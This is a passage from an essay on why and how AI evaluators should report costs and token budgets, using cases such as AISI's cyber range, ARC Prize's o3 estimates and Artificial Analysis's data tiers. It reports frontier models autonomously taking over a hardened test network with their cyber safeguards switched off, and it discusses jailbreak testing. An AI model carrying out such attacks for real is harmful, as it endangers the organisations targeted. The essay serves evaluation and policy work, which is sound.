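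These estimates cover only the model usage in each run. Twelve runs at the median price would cost about $2,000. The whole evaluation presumably cost much more, because AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Dividing the median cost by that figure gives about $2.30 per million tokens. GPT-6 Astra's list price for uncached input is $10 per million, so if the newer model has similar prices, most of its tokens must have come from the cache.

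The $168 is not the price of breaking into a real company. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what the public can do with them. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an attack, and some standard protections were off. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, although they had no login details. All of this probably made the attack easier or cheaper. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, which left the models less to search but fewer ways in.

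Other conditions may have made the models look less capable than they are. Zorz reports AISI's view that better scaffolding, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The most useful details about Sol's failed attempts would be how much each one spent and whether the model was still making progress when it stopped.

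Reporting budgets would also help readers compare results from different evaluators. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, whereas AISI saw the same model take over a hardened network 11 times. These findings don't contradict each other, because the targets were different. But readers can't attribute the difference in results to the targets without knowing that the budgets were similar.

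### Expensive to test now, cheap to use later

In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a short talk from May 2025, Ben Cottier argued that two trends make thorough testing urgent. Reasoning models perform better when people spend more to run them, so finding out what they can do is expensive, perhaps millions of dollars a year. The price of a given level of performance also falls quickly. An ability that only an expensive test would reveal today may soon be cheap enough for many people to use, and governments that skipped the test will have had no time to prepare.

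If prices fall 13-fold a year, the average rate that Roodman and Bye estimated, a successful attack that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. That rate may not apply to hacking, but AISI's results also show a falling cost. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy for 61% less than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released the two models only a few months apart.

Open-weight models provide similar evidence. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI found that two of the leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI also paired open models with closed ones and compared their costs on tasks that both models solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek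 V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

The DeepSeek figure comes from tasks that both models always solve, which are probably among the easier ones. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro made less progress than an older and weaker Claude model. A 100-million-token run there cost $1.19 with DeepSeek and $85 with Opus 4.5, but the DeepSeek run also achieved less. AISI based these costs on the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open models through other companies.

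Cottier's estimate of the testing cost is also plausible. AISI mentions a recent model that used up to a billion tokens on a software task that would take a person weeks. At $2.30 per million tokens, an attempt of that length would cost $2,300, and five attempts at each of 100 such tasks would cost $1.15 million for one model. AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive tests from cheaper ones. This would reduce the cost, but the predictions could miss an ability that appears only late in a long attempt.

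The opposing view is that a very expensive capability is less dangerous for now. If each successful attack costs $1 million, most criminals can't afford one and few groups could carry out hundreds. Defenders also have time to prepare before the price falls. McFadyen and colleagues address both concerns by treating results at high budgets as evidence of what well-resourced attackers could do, and results at low budgets as evidence of how accessible the ability is to everyone else.

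A high cost protects people only when it is large compared with what an attacker stands to gain. A cost of $429 won't deter a criminal who expects $100,000 from an attack, and $1 million may not deter a government that wants military secrets.

Someone persuaded by Cottier would want evaluators to publish results at high budgets, say whether scores were still rising, and include token counts so that others can recalculate the cost as prices fall. Someone worried mainly about present danger would want results at low budgets and the cost of each success at today's prices. A curve of scores against budget, with token counts and dated prices, would serve both.

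Cottier's argument seems stronger for irreversible decisions. Once a developer releases a model's weights, people can keep copies and run them more cheaply every year, so the developer needs to know what the model could do with a very large budget. Current costs are a more reasonable guide to who should have access to a closed model, because the developer can tighten the rules later.

### Budgets in safety frameworks and system cards

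Developers describe a new model's tests and risks in a document called a system card, and often judge the results against thresholds in their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework sets no spending limit in its definition of the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can, for example, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

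The missing spending limit causes no difficulty when a model succeeds for $168. According to Thesis9, OpenAI's system card of 17 November rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and AISI thinks its own results support that rating. The limit matters more when a model fails. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", and that lower rating depends on how much spending the testers thought was enough. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level, which is a more careful claim than saying a model lacks an ability.

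Tests of safeguards have the same problem. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as much more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. Failure to break a safeguard is also a negative result, so readers need to know how many attempts the testers made and how long they tried.

AISI wrote in March that some organisations report their limits on tokens, steps, time and spending, but that the practice was not yet consistent. By July AISI was more positive, and credited leading providers with supporting better evaluation and reporting.

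Brown goes further and proposes updating the safety frameworks themselves to account for realistic high-compute use. Someone would have to decide what is realistic. A framework could specify a type of attacker, such as a criminal group with $100,000 to spend, and require tests up to that budget or until the score levels off. Rules based only on training compute would not account for the compute spent when a model is used. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that as inference contributes more to performance, such rules may become less useful for deciding which models need extra scrutiny.

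### Whether cost figures could help attackers

Publishing the cost of a harmful capability carries some risk. Would-be attackers can learn from the figure that an attack is affordable, which model to choose, and perhaps how long to persist. Someone who gave GPT-6 Astra ten hours and saw no result might give up, unless they knew that the model typically needed more than 40.

However, much of this information is available without the cost figure. The announcement that a model can do something harmful is probably more useful to attackers than the price, which they can estimate from their own bills. Attackers have also found cheap AI on their own. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen AI reduce attackers' costs, largely by letting them combine widely available hacking software with cheap open models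 or illegally resold access to closed ones.

Defenders, however, have few other ways to get this information. A hospital can't easily run its own version of Zero Energy, but it can use the published cost to judge whether to expect skilled attacks from a few rich adversaries or from many poor ones.

The risk also depends on the model and on how much detail evaluators publish. AISI's $168 figure is for a closed model with its safeguards off, which most people can't buy. A low figure for an open model is more sensitive, because users can remove its safeguards. A total cost contains no instructions, but a breakdown of spending by stage could reveal which parts of an attack are hard and where persistence helps. Evaluators could publish the totals and the overall curve, and share the detailed logs only with the developer and the government agencies responsible for defence. If even the total seems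 risky, as it might for biological weapons, they could publish a range or wait until protections are in place.

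## What keeps evaluators from publishing costs

Some evaluators have commercial reasons to withhold cost data. Gundlach and colleagues complained that private firms such as Artificial Analysis make benchmark costs and historical prices hard to obtain. Such firms run tests that many academic groups can't afford. Work on ∞Bench, a benchmark of very long documents, cost $5,000 for GPT-4 alone.

For Artificial Analysis, the complaint is now mostly out of date about costs and still right about historical prices.

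### What Artificial Analysis discloses

The company disclosed some of its costs in 2025. It had spent about $5,200 testing 12 reasoning models (roughly $430 each) and about $2,400 testing more than 80 others (roughly $30 each), according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI's o1 cost $2,767 to run on seven benchmarks, while GPT-4o cost $109, because o1 generated eight times as many tokens and each token cost more.

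By January 2026, Artificial Analysis's website showed the cost of running its whole Intelligence Index, as co-founder George Cameron mentioned in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026). These totals were therefore public when Gundlach and colleagues revised their paper in March, but they needed the cost of running single benchmarks such as GPQA-Diamond, which an index total doesn't provide. In June, Artificial Analysis added cost, time and output tokens per task for every model.

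Today the amount of detail depends on what the reader pays.

| Access | Cost data | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Charts of cost per task, split by kind of token | Free |
| Free data feed | Total index cost, cost per task, current token prices | Free |
| Pro | Token counts for the index and for each benchmark | $417 a month per seat |
| Commercial | Prices and costs for each company that sells a model | By quotation |

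For example, the free feed lists the cost of running GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, as $3,495.62 for the index and $5.01 per task. A Pro subscriber can also see that the model used 51,246 input tokens and 1,406,523 output tokens on GPQA-Diamond, which would cost $6.26 at the model's current prices. Gundlach and colleagues had to reconstruct figures like this from archived web pages.

Agent benchmarks are harder to price from these data. In an example from Artificial Analysis's documentation, the model read 10.3 billion input tokens over the whole index, with no separate count for cached tokens. At the normal input price, all of these tokens would cost $14,415, about five times the $2,901 that the company reports for input.

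The documentation describes records of speed, delays, errors and cache use, but not of past prices. These records go back up to 90 days and are available only to Commercial customers. The "raw measurements" on offer are speed tests of approved providers, not logs of what a model did on each task.

Artificial Analysis' *The model intelligence API* also limits the free feed to internal use, so a researcher would need separate permission to publish a dataset built from it. The free and Pro versions are for organisations with fewer than 150 employees, which on a literal reading excludes most universities, though the company offers academic discounts on request. Epoch AI's *Use this data*, by contrast, lets anyone download, use and republish its benchmark data if they give credit.

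### Data that pays for the testing

Artificial Analysis says that it sells the more detailed data, so it's fairly safe to infer that it withholds the data in order to sell it.

Artificial Analysis co-founder Micah Hill-Smith told Latent Space that the company had just over 20 staff and two main groups of customers. Businesses that use AI buy reports and advice, and companies that build AI pay for private tests. This income supports a free public website. If the company had to give everything away, it might run fewer tests, and researchers would then have less data.

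Artificial Analysis would lose fewer sales by publishing old data than current data. A company choosing a provider wants this week's prices and speeds and has little use for those from 2024, but a researcher studying price trends needs the old figures most. Artificial Analysis could therefore publish each month's price list a year later and lose few sales. It may still lose some, since Artificial Analysis' *Access the world's leading insights on AI* lists a market model with forecasts among the products for large customers, and old prices may feed into that model. But these list prices were already public, and anyone who saved them at the time could publish them.

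### A model without a price: o3 in December 2024

ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 before the model had a price.

In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize reports that it tested o3 at two settings at OpenAI's direction. One produced 6 samples per puzzle and the other 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computation. On 100 puzzles that ARC Prize keeps off the internet, o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples and 87.5% with 1,024.

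ARC Prize published a cost for the cheaper setting only. In its original note, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024), it explained that the other cost was unavailable because "pricing and feature availability is still TBD". The note did include the multiple of 172 between the two settings, so readers could multiply the published cost of about $20 per puzzle by 172 and get roughly $3,400. This is probably the source of the $3,000 figure that Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* (2025) describes as ARC Prize's initial estimate.

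Multiplying the cheaper setting's cost by 172 didn't always give a reliable estimate for the expensive one. On a separate set of 400 public puzzles, the cheaper setting cost $6,677. ARC Prize's table shows that the expensive setting used only 86 times as many tokens on those puzzles (9.5 billion, compared with 111 million), so at the same price per token it would have cost about $570,000. Multiplying by 172 gives $1.15 million.

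In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the prices of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. Its co-founder Mike Knoop said that o1-pro was a closer match because of the amount of computation o3 had used, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched again, to the price of o3-pro. These are the costs per puzzle on the set of 100:

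| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Cheaper setting | Expensive setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About $60 | $20 | Not published (about $3,400) |
| March 2025 | $600 | About $200 | About $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

The $60 is the published cost divided by the number of tokens. The two larger estimates for the expensive setting are its 5.7 billion tokens multiplied by each price. News reports rounded the March estimate to $30,000. All three rows describe the same run, with the same tokens and score.

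The choice of price could have affected o3's place on the leaderboard, which had a $10,000 spending limit. The cheaper run cost $2,680 at o3-pro's price, which was within the limit, but would have cost about $20,100 at o1-pro's price.

ARC Prize's table still mixes two prices as a result of the changes. The cheaper run on the 400 public puzzles is listed at $66,772, or $167 per puzzle, which matches o1-pro's price. The rest of the table uses o3-pro's price, at which that run would cost about $8,900, or $22 per puzzle. A reader comparing the two settings on these puzzles would therefore conclude that the expensive one cost 11 times as much, although it used 86 times as many tokens.

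The version of o3 that scored 87.5% never had an official price, so every dollar figure for it is based on another model's price. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, but that was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested. Customers also could not get the amount of computation used in the December test, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

Evaluators have good reason to leave out the dollar cost when a model's price is undecided, but the other measures don't depend on price. ARC Prize's table lists tokens, samples and minutes per puzzle, and those figures have not needed correction. Evaluators in the same position could publish token counts immediately and add a dated dollar estimate once the price is set.

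### Early access, credits and discounts

Developers sometimes let evaluators test a model before its release. Hill-Smith said this creates a risk of manipulation, because the model a developer provides privately may differ from the one it later sells. Artificial Analysis therefore opens accounts under other names and repeats its tests as an ordinary customer.

Agreements about unreleased models may also stop evaluators from publishing costs, though this is an inference. If they do, the restriction should matter only until the model is released. After that, the evaluator can calculate the cost by multiplying the token counts from its anonymous tests, which don't depend on a private agreement, by the public price. But when a developer pays for private tests, it may never want the results published, and outsiders may never learn that the tests took place.

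Some evaluators also pay less than the list price. ARC Prize thanked OpenAI for credits that paid for additional testing of o3 and o4-mini. When the host of Latent Space asked Artificial Analysis whether it had special deals with developers, it said there was "a mix" and gave no details.

No evaluator here cites credits or discounts as a reason for withholding costs, but they might be one. Suppose a run costs $3,500 at list prices and the evaluator has a confidential 40% discount. If it publishes the $2,100 it paid, it reveals the discount and misleads buyers who would have to pay $3,500. It can avoid both problems by publishing the list-price cost instead. ARC Prize did something similar with o3, publishing costs on ARC-AGI-2 of $1.22 per task at low effort and $2.52 at medium effort, even though OpenAI had provided credits.

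Readers should still know about the credits, because they bear on the evaluator's independence. A sentence such as "the developer paid for this run" would be enough and wouldn't reveal the terms.

### Private tests and hidden tokens

Many evaluators keep their questions secret so that developers can't train on them. Truong, Wang and colleagues explain in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that this matters more for AI than for school exams, because an evaluator testing a commercial model has to send every question to the developer's computers, where the developer could record it.

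Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's questions, answer keys and scoring thresholds private, while publishing what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. They don't discuss costs, but evaluators can safely publish a run's total cost too, since nobody can work out a question from it.

Evaluators already publish costs for private benchmarks. ARC Prize reported the cost of running o3 on puzzles it doesn't publish. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a cyber defence index that includes two private benchmarks, one from Collinear AI and one from the web company Vercel, and showed the cost per task for both.

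Complete logs are harder to publish because they contain the questions and often the answers. An evaluator could instead publish the token counts for each task, broken down by type, under a code that doesn't identify the task. Outsiders could then check the total and see whether a few tasks account for most of it.

Missing token counts would be a more basic obstacle, because evaluators need them to calculate cost from token prices. Artificial Analysis says this is rare. When a provider doesn't report token counts, Artificial Analysis counts the tokens with a standard tokenizer. This count presumably can't include hidden reasoning text, so the estimate could be much too low for a reasoning model. Evaluators who publish such a figure should mark it as a minimum.

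### Ties to the companies under test

An evaluator that earns money from AI companies may not want to embarrass them. Truong and colleagues warn that a private organisation that creates a benchmark, tests the models, and also sells access or advice could subtly shape the benchmark to suit paying clients.

Artificial Analysis has several ties to the AI industry. Some of its customers build AI, although its policy bars providers from paying for a listing, a better result or a change of method. According to the company's *The benchmark of AI*, its investors include Adam D'Angelo, who has served on OpenAI's board, and Guillermo Rauch, the founder of Vercel, which supplied one of the cyber benchmarks. Two of the friendlier accounts of the company also come from investors. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* discloses that Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, is one, and Shawn Wang, who conducted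 the Latent Space interview, is another.

Little evidence supports the suspicion that evaluators' ties to AI companies suppress cost figures. Artificial Analysis publishes unfavorable cost figures for Anthropic and OpenAI models, including $26.54 per task for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize accepted credits from OpenAI and still published a cost estimate for o3 that was ten times the earlier one.

An evaluator's ties to a developer can also have subtler effects. In December 2024, OpenAI chose the two compute settings at which ARC Prize tested o3, and the two were far apart. If o3 had reached 85% with a tenth of the higher setting's computation, the results would not have shown it. Evaluators could reduce this concern by stating who chose the settings and who paid, and by choosing at least one budget themselves.

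### What evaluations cost the people who run them

Most of these obstacles concern what an evaluator publishes. The evaluation bill also determines who can run a test in the first place.

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's tests, or roughly $500 to run each model once on each benchmark. An independent reproduction cost $46,000 for 242 runs. Evaluating one agent on PaperBench costs about $9,500.

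Repeating runs multiplies these costs. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000, and running one agent on all of PaperBench eight times would cost about $76,000. Comparing six models on PaperBench with three runs each would cost $171,000.

Running each task eight times is useful for measuring consistency, which can be much worse than the average score suggests. In one case from τ-bench, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight. An evaluator who only wants to compare average scores may need only two or three runs, or may learn more by adding tasks.

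Artificial Analysis's own testing costs have grown. Hill-Smith recalled spending hundreds of dollars on all its testing when the company started. Fully testing Claude Opus 4.8 alone cost over $4,000, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk by Cameron.

The company's published costs are also lower than its bills. Cameron told Latent Space that the published index cost counted each benchmark once and that repeats made the real cost "a lot higher." If the $3,496 for GLM-5.3 still counts each benchmark once, the current index's repeats would bring the token charges to about $8,600, before grading and other expenses, and another evaluator who budgeted from the published figure would run out of money less than halfway through.

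Some evaluations were already expensive in 2022, when HELM, a Stanford project that tested 30 models in 42 scenarios, used roughly $100,000 of model charges and computing. Researchers later found they could cut HELM's computation 100- to 200-fold and get nearly the same ranking, which would lower the cost to between $500 and $1,000. For agents, the best comparable method cuts the work only 2- to 3.5-fold. That would lower the leaderboard's $40,000 cost to between $11,000 and $20,000, which is still too much for many groups.

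Sometimes the cheaper test measures less. OpenAI made a version of PaperBench for groups that couldn't afford the full one. The cheaper version costs about $4,200, but it doesn't run the agent's code, so it can't be used to check whether the replication works.

Evaluations that use short questions are still affordable. *Our Experience Running Independent Evaluations on LLMs* describes a small team that spent about $2,040 on 105 university mathematics problems in Spanish and on testing several models with them. Of this, $1,750 was prize money for the people who wrote the problems, and $290 paid for computing. That $290 is about 3% of the cost of one PaperBench evaluation.

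The $2,040 excludes the team's own time, which was probably its main expense. The team estimates that about three full-time staff could repeat the project in three to four months. Even at a hypothetical salary of $4,000 a month each, their pay would total $36,000 to $48,000. The team also found that averaging two runs removed most of the instability in its rankings, so repeating runs to get reliable results added little to its costs.

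Limited staff time might also keep evaluators from publishing costs, although this is an inference. Recording costs should take little work, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi's short patches showed, but checking the figures takes longer. The double counting on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and the outdated row in ARC Prize's table show how easily errors get through. An evaluator with no time to check its dollar figures could publish the raw token counts, with a warning, and let others calculate the costs.

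### Who can check developers' claims

The small team's experience suggests that anyone can still run independent evaluations that use short questions. Developers increasingly advertise their models with results on long agent tasks, and those who can afford to check these results are mostly government institutes, well-funded non-profits, companies like Artificial Analysis, and rival developers. Academics and journalists run out of money first. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* warns that testing could become concentrated in the companies that build the models.

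Waiting for prices to fall won't help much. Someone checking a claim about a particular model has to pay to run that model, and Zhu's figures show that existing models' list prices fall slowly. By the time a newer model could do the same tasks cheaply, few people would care whether the original claim was true.

*Benchmarking Costs Climb* calls on the industry to support independent evaluators. Money or credits from developers would let more people run tests, but would also create more of the ties that make readers suspicious. The risk would be smaller if developers paid into a common fund and had no say over who received the money or what they tested. Sharing results would also help, since several groups now pay to run the same models on the same benchmarks.

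Developers could also make their claims cheaper to check by publishing results and token counts for each task. Suppose a developer reports a score of 80% on 300 tasks that cost $5 each. Rerunning all of them would cost $1,500, but a university group could rerun 30 chosen at random for $150. The margin of error would be about 14 points, so the group couldn't tell 80% from 75%, but it would probably notice if the true score was 50%. It could also check whether the tasks used about as many tokens as the developer reported.

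## What a cost record should contain

Three recent proposals at least partly cover which cost figures an evaluator should publish: Every Eval Ever, Evaluation Cards and the resource envelope. All three have places for information about a run's resources, but none requires a cost figure for every result.

### Every Eval Ever

Every Eval Ever is a file format for evaluation results and a public database of results in that format. It is a project of the EvalEval Coalition, a community of AI evaluation researchers. Its leaders include people at IBM, Hugging Face and the Technical University of Munich, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. By May 2026 the database held results for 22,235 models.

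In the main record for each result, contributors must state where the result came from, which model and testing software produced it, and the score. The date of the test is optional. Contributors can add a second file with an entry for each task, and each entry has optional fields for token counts, response times and errors. Cached and reasoning tokens have their own fields, but prices and costs do not.

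Some costs get into the database anyway, through converters that volunteers have written to copy results from particular leaderboards. The ARC Prize converter copies cost per task and total cost. The converter for SciArena, a leaderboard from the Allen Institute for AI, copies the cost per 100 calls. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 converter copies accuracy and its standard error but no cost. The database therefore has costs for only some benchmarks, and in different units.

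Even these patchy figures let Batzner and colleagues compare scaffolds running the same model. On CocoaBench, a benchmark for digital agents, the Codex and OpenClaw scaffolds reached the same accuracy with GPT-5.4, but Codex was cheaper and faster. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Code cost less than the CORE-Agent scaffold with both Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, but it was more accurate with one model and less accurate with the other.

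IBM Research explains that the project lets contributors leave fields blank so that it doesn't lose valuable results. About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers. Requiring token counts for every result would probably exclude most of them. This requirement would work better on a leaderboard that accepts only new submissions, which doesn't have this problem.

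Batzner and colleagues write that future work should make costs easier to derive from the format. The coalition was still revising the format in July 2026, when EvalEval's *Review summary* counted 79 open comments. None of the comments it lists is about cost, but one reviewer asked how to record systems that pass work between several models, and a reply said that support would come later. This affects cost reporting because models have different prices, so the record for an agent that delegates to a cheaper model needs a separate token count for each model.

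### Evaluation Cards

Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards on Every Eval Ever. The cards are web pages that show results alongside information about the benchmark and warnings about missing details. Researchers can open a technical view, and policymakers and other non-specialists get a plain-language summary. Disclosure is voluntary, and the cards don't grade anyone for missing details.

To repeat a test on most benchmarks, someone would need to know the model's temperature and token limit. For agents, they would also need to know the testing software, the plan of steps and the limits on the run. In a version of the Every Eval Ever format on Hugging Face, these run limits cover time, messages and tokens. Reuel and colleagues found no run limits for any of the agent results in their collection.

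These checks cover the budget an evaluator allowed, not the amount the system used. If two agents each had a limit of 5 million tokens, and one stopped after 200,000 while the other used all 5 million, their cards would look the same. The checks also leave out hardware.

When a prompt is missing, the plain-language view displays the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." A similar sentence about missing cost information would be easy to add and would alert readers who wouldn't think to look for that information.

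### The resource envelope

Emadi proposes a more detailed record for studies that claim one way of spending money or computation is better than another. This "resource envelope" covers the task, development, the limits on the run, the resources it used, the information available to the system, its design, its rules for choosing an answer and stopping, the costs left out, and how the researchers set up the comparison. The entry for resources used includes tokens, calls, response times, memory, and either the hardware or a dated price.

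Which entries a researcher must fill in depends on the claim. Emadi gives an example of two equally good systems. One costs 5,000 units to develop and 0.04 per query, and the other costs 1,600 to develop and 0.09 per query. Their total costs are equal at

(5,000 − 1,600) / (0.09 − 0.04) = 68,000 queries.

A record with only the cost per query would always make the first system look cheaper, although it costs more in total below 68,000 queries. Anyone who claims that a system is cheaper overall therefore has to report its development cost.

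Emadi also asks researchers to mark a figure as "unknown" if they don't have it and "excluded" if they deliberately left it out, and to explain how the omission affects the comparison. This is sensible because a reader could take a blank in a cost column to mean unknown, excluded or zero.

As a test, Emadi filled in the envelope for a 2025 study by Snell and colleagues. Their method estimated how hard each mathematics problem was and chose a strategy to suit, matching the accuracy of a simpler method with up to four times less computation. The researchers generated 2,048 answers per question to estimate difficulty, and they disclosed that they had left this work out of their computation totals. The largest budget in their search experiments was 256 answers, so the uncounted work was at least eight times the counted work. Anyone who repeated the whole procedure for each new question would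 use more computation than they saved. Estimating difficulty with less computation might preserve the saving, but the study doesn't establish whether it would.

The envelope is still one researcher's proposal, and Emadi says that its usefulness and the work it requires need testing.

| Item | Every Eval Ever | Evaluation Cards' check for repeating a test | Resource envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the run | Optional | Warning if missing | Included |
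| Tokens used | Optional, per task | Not checked | Included |
| Price and its date | No field | Not checked | Included |
| Failures and timeouts | Optional error field | Not checked | Included |
| Model that grades answers | Optional, separate from the tested model | Not checked | No separate entry |
| Costs left out | No field | Not checked | Included |

### What regulators and conferences ask for

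The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, includes a form for documenting each model. Developers enter the computation and energy they used for training, and the computation the model needs for a sample inference task. They must give this information to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. The code encourages them to consider publishing it but doesn't require them to. Because the form describes a model rather than a benchmark run, a regulator couldn't use it to work out what a published score cost.

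Academic conferences come closer to asking for the cost of a result. Dhar and colleagues examined the checklists that authors complete when submitting papers to the ACL conferences on language processing and to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Both checklists include questions about the resources used in experiments, but Dhar and colleagues caution that including an item doesn't show that authors follow it. The checklists also apply only to papers, so a developer who announces scores on a product page doesn't have to complete one.

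### A record for a single run

This invented record combines the most useful parts of the three proposals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model X, version of 3 November 2026, high effort, with scaffold Y 2.1 |
| Benchmark | Version 1.2, 200 tasks, one attempt each |
| Date of run | 10 November 2026 |
| Limits per task | 5 million tokens and 60 minutes |
| Score | 60%, with a margin of error of 7 points |
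| Outcomes | 120 solved, 60 wrong, 20 timed out |
| Fresh input | 10 million tokens at $5 per million: $50 |
| Cached input | 200 million tokens at $0.50 per million: $100 |
| Reasoning | 4 million tokens at $25 per million: $100 |
| Visible output | 2 million tokens at $25 per million: $50 |
| **Run price** | **$300, or $1.50 per task** |
| Share of run price from timeouts | $90 |
| Median time per task | 14 minutes |
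| Grading by model Z | $50 |
| Attempts lost to a fault in the evaluator's server | $6 |
| Virtual machines | $24 (estimate) |
| **Evaluation bill** | **$380, excluding staff time** |
| Energy | Unknown |
| Source of token counts | The provider's usage records |
| Source of prices | The provider's public list on the day of the run |
| Who paid | The evaluator, without credits from the developer |

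A cost record should list the limits and the amounts used separately. The evaluator allowed up to a billion tokens across the 200 tasks, but the system used 216 million. A reader who knew only the limit could overestimate token use almost fivefold. The limit still matters because the system reached it on 10% of the tasks and might have solved some of them with more time.

The 20 timeouts cost $4.50 each on average, compared with $1.17 for the other 180 tasks. If the evaluator dropped the timeouts from the results, the system would appear to score 67% at $1.17 per task, a higher score and a lower cost than its real ones. If the evaluator counted the timeouts as failures but recorded no cost for them, the average would be $1.05 per task, 30% too low. Emadi warns especially against the second mistake, because it hides how much failed tasks cost.

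The $6 spent on attempts lost to the server fault belongs in the evaluation bill but not in the run price, because a customer using the model wouldn't have had that fault. If the agent had caused the crash, the cost would belong in the run price.

Grading also belongs only in the evaluation bill. Including it would raise the run price to $1.75 per task. But some systems use another model to check their answers before submitting them. Customers would pay for that check, so it belongs in the run price.

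The record should also show which figures the evaluator measured and which were reported by the provider, estimated or calculated. The token counts come from the provider, and the evaluator can't recount the hidden reasoning tokens. The virtual machine cost is an estimate based on an hourly rate. The run price is calculated, and the evaluator can check it against the provider's invoice after allowing for discounts and credits. If the evaluator had counted cached tokens twice, the calculated price would be $400 and the invoice would be $300.

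### Recalculating the cost later

As Kapoor and colleagues recommended, publishing token counts lets readers update the cost when prices change. Suppose that a year later the provider has halved its output price to $12.50 per million tokens and left its other prices alone. The same run would cost

$50 + $100 + $50 + $25 = $225,

or about $1.13 per task. A reader who had only the original $1.50 couldn't calculate this, because the effect of the price cut depends on how much of the cost was output.

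A cost record should give separate counts for tokens billed at different rates. Without a count of cached input tokens, a reader would calculate the cost of the original run as $1,200, four times the correct figure.

A cost record should include the date of the prices so that readers can check the original calculation. A date would have made it easier to notice that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard was using old prices for o3. The record should also name the company that ran the model. Every Eval Ever lacks this information for about 99% of its results, so readers couldn't tell whose prices to use even if they had complete token counts.

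The coalition has had to work without this data itself. To estimate the cost of reproducing the results in the database, Batzner and colleagues assumed that every test had 1,000 questions, with 100 input tokens and 20 output tokens per question. With a cheap model and no grading, 230,000 tests would cost about $4,100. With an expensive model and an allowance for grading, they would cost about $368,000, or 89 times as much. If the records had included token counts and dated prices, Batzner and colleagues could have added up the costs instead of relying on these assumptions.

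### A shorter record for confidential results

An evaluator may be unable to publish everything, for example because the company sells detailed data or the model is unreleased. A shorter record could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System, benchmark and date | As in the full record |
| Score | 60%, with a margin of error of 7 points |
| Limits per task | 5 million tokens and 60 minutes, reached on 10% of tasks |
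| Cost per task | Between $1 and $2 at list prices |
| Excluded | Grading, virtual machines and staff time |
| Token counts and prices | For release on 10 November 2027 |

A cost range is enough for many comparisons. Suppose system P scores 52% on the same benchmark and costs $3 per task. Model X costs at most $2, so it is better on both cost and score if its lead in score is real. But a system that costs $1.60 falls within X's range, so nobody outside the company can tell which of the two is cheaper.

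If both records leave out some costs, Emadi's method shows whether the omissions could reverse the ranking. Let S be the amount by which A's reported cost is lower than B's, and let u be the cost that each record omits. A is still at least as cheap as B when

u(A) − u(B) ≤ S.

In this example, X's reported cost is at least $1 lower than P's. If omitted costs per task are between $0.10 and $0.60 for X and between $0.05 and $0.20 for P, they reduce X's advantage by at most $0.60 − $0.05 = $0.55, so X is still cheaper. If X's omitted costs could be as high as $1.20, the reduction could reach $1.15 and the ranking might be wrong.

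The evaluator should set the price ranges before the tests so that it can't choose ranges that favor a particular system. Each range should be twice the previous one, such as $0.50 to $1, $1 to $2 and $2 to $4. These ranges would make a ninefold difference obvious, like the one between the two web agents on Online Mind2Web, but they could hide the 17% difference between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon.

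Readers can also use a range to roughly estimate the cost per correct answer, which is between $1.67 and $3.33 for X. They can't use it to recalculate the cost at new prices or find out why one system costs more than another. They could do both with the delayed token counts, but these would come too late for most buyers. Researchers who study price trends could wait for the counts, if the evaluator saved the price list on the day of the run.

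### Whether shared logs would save money

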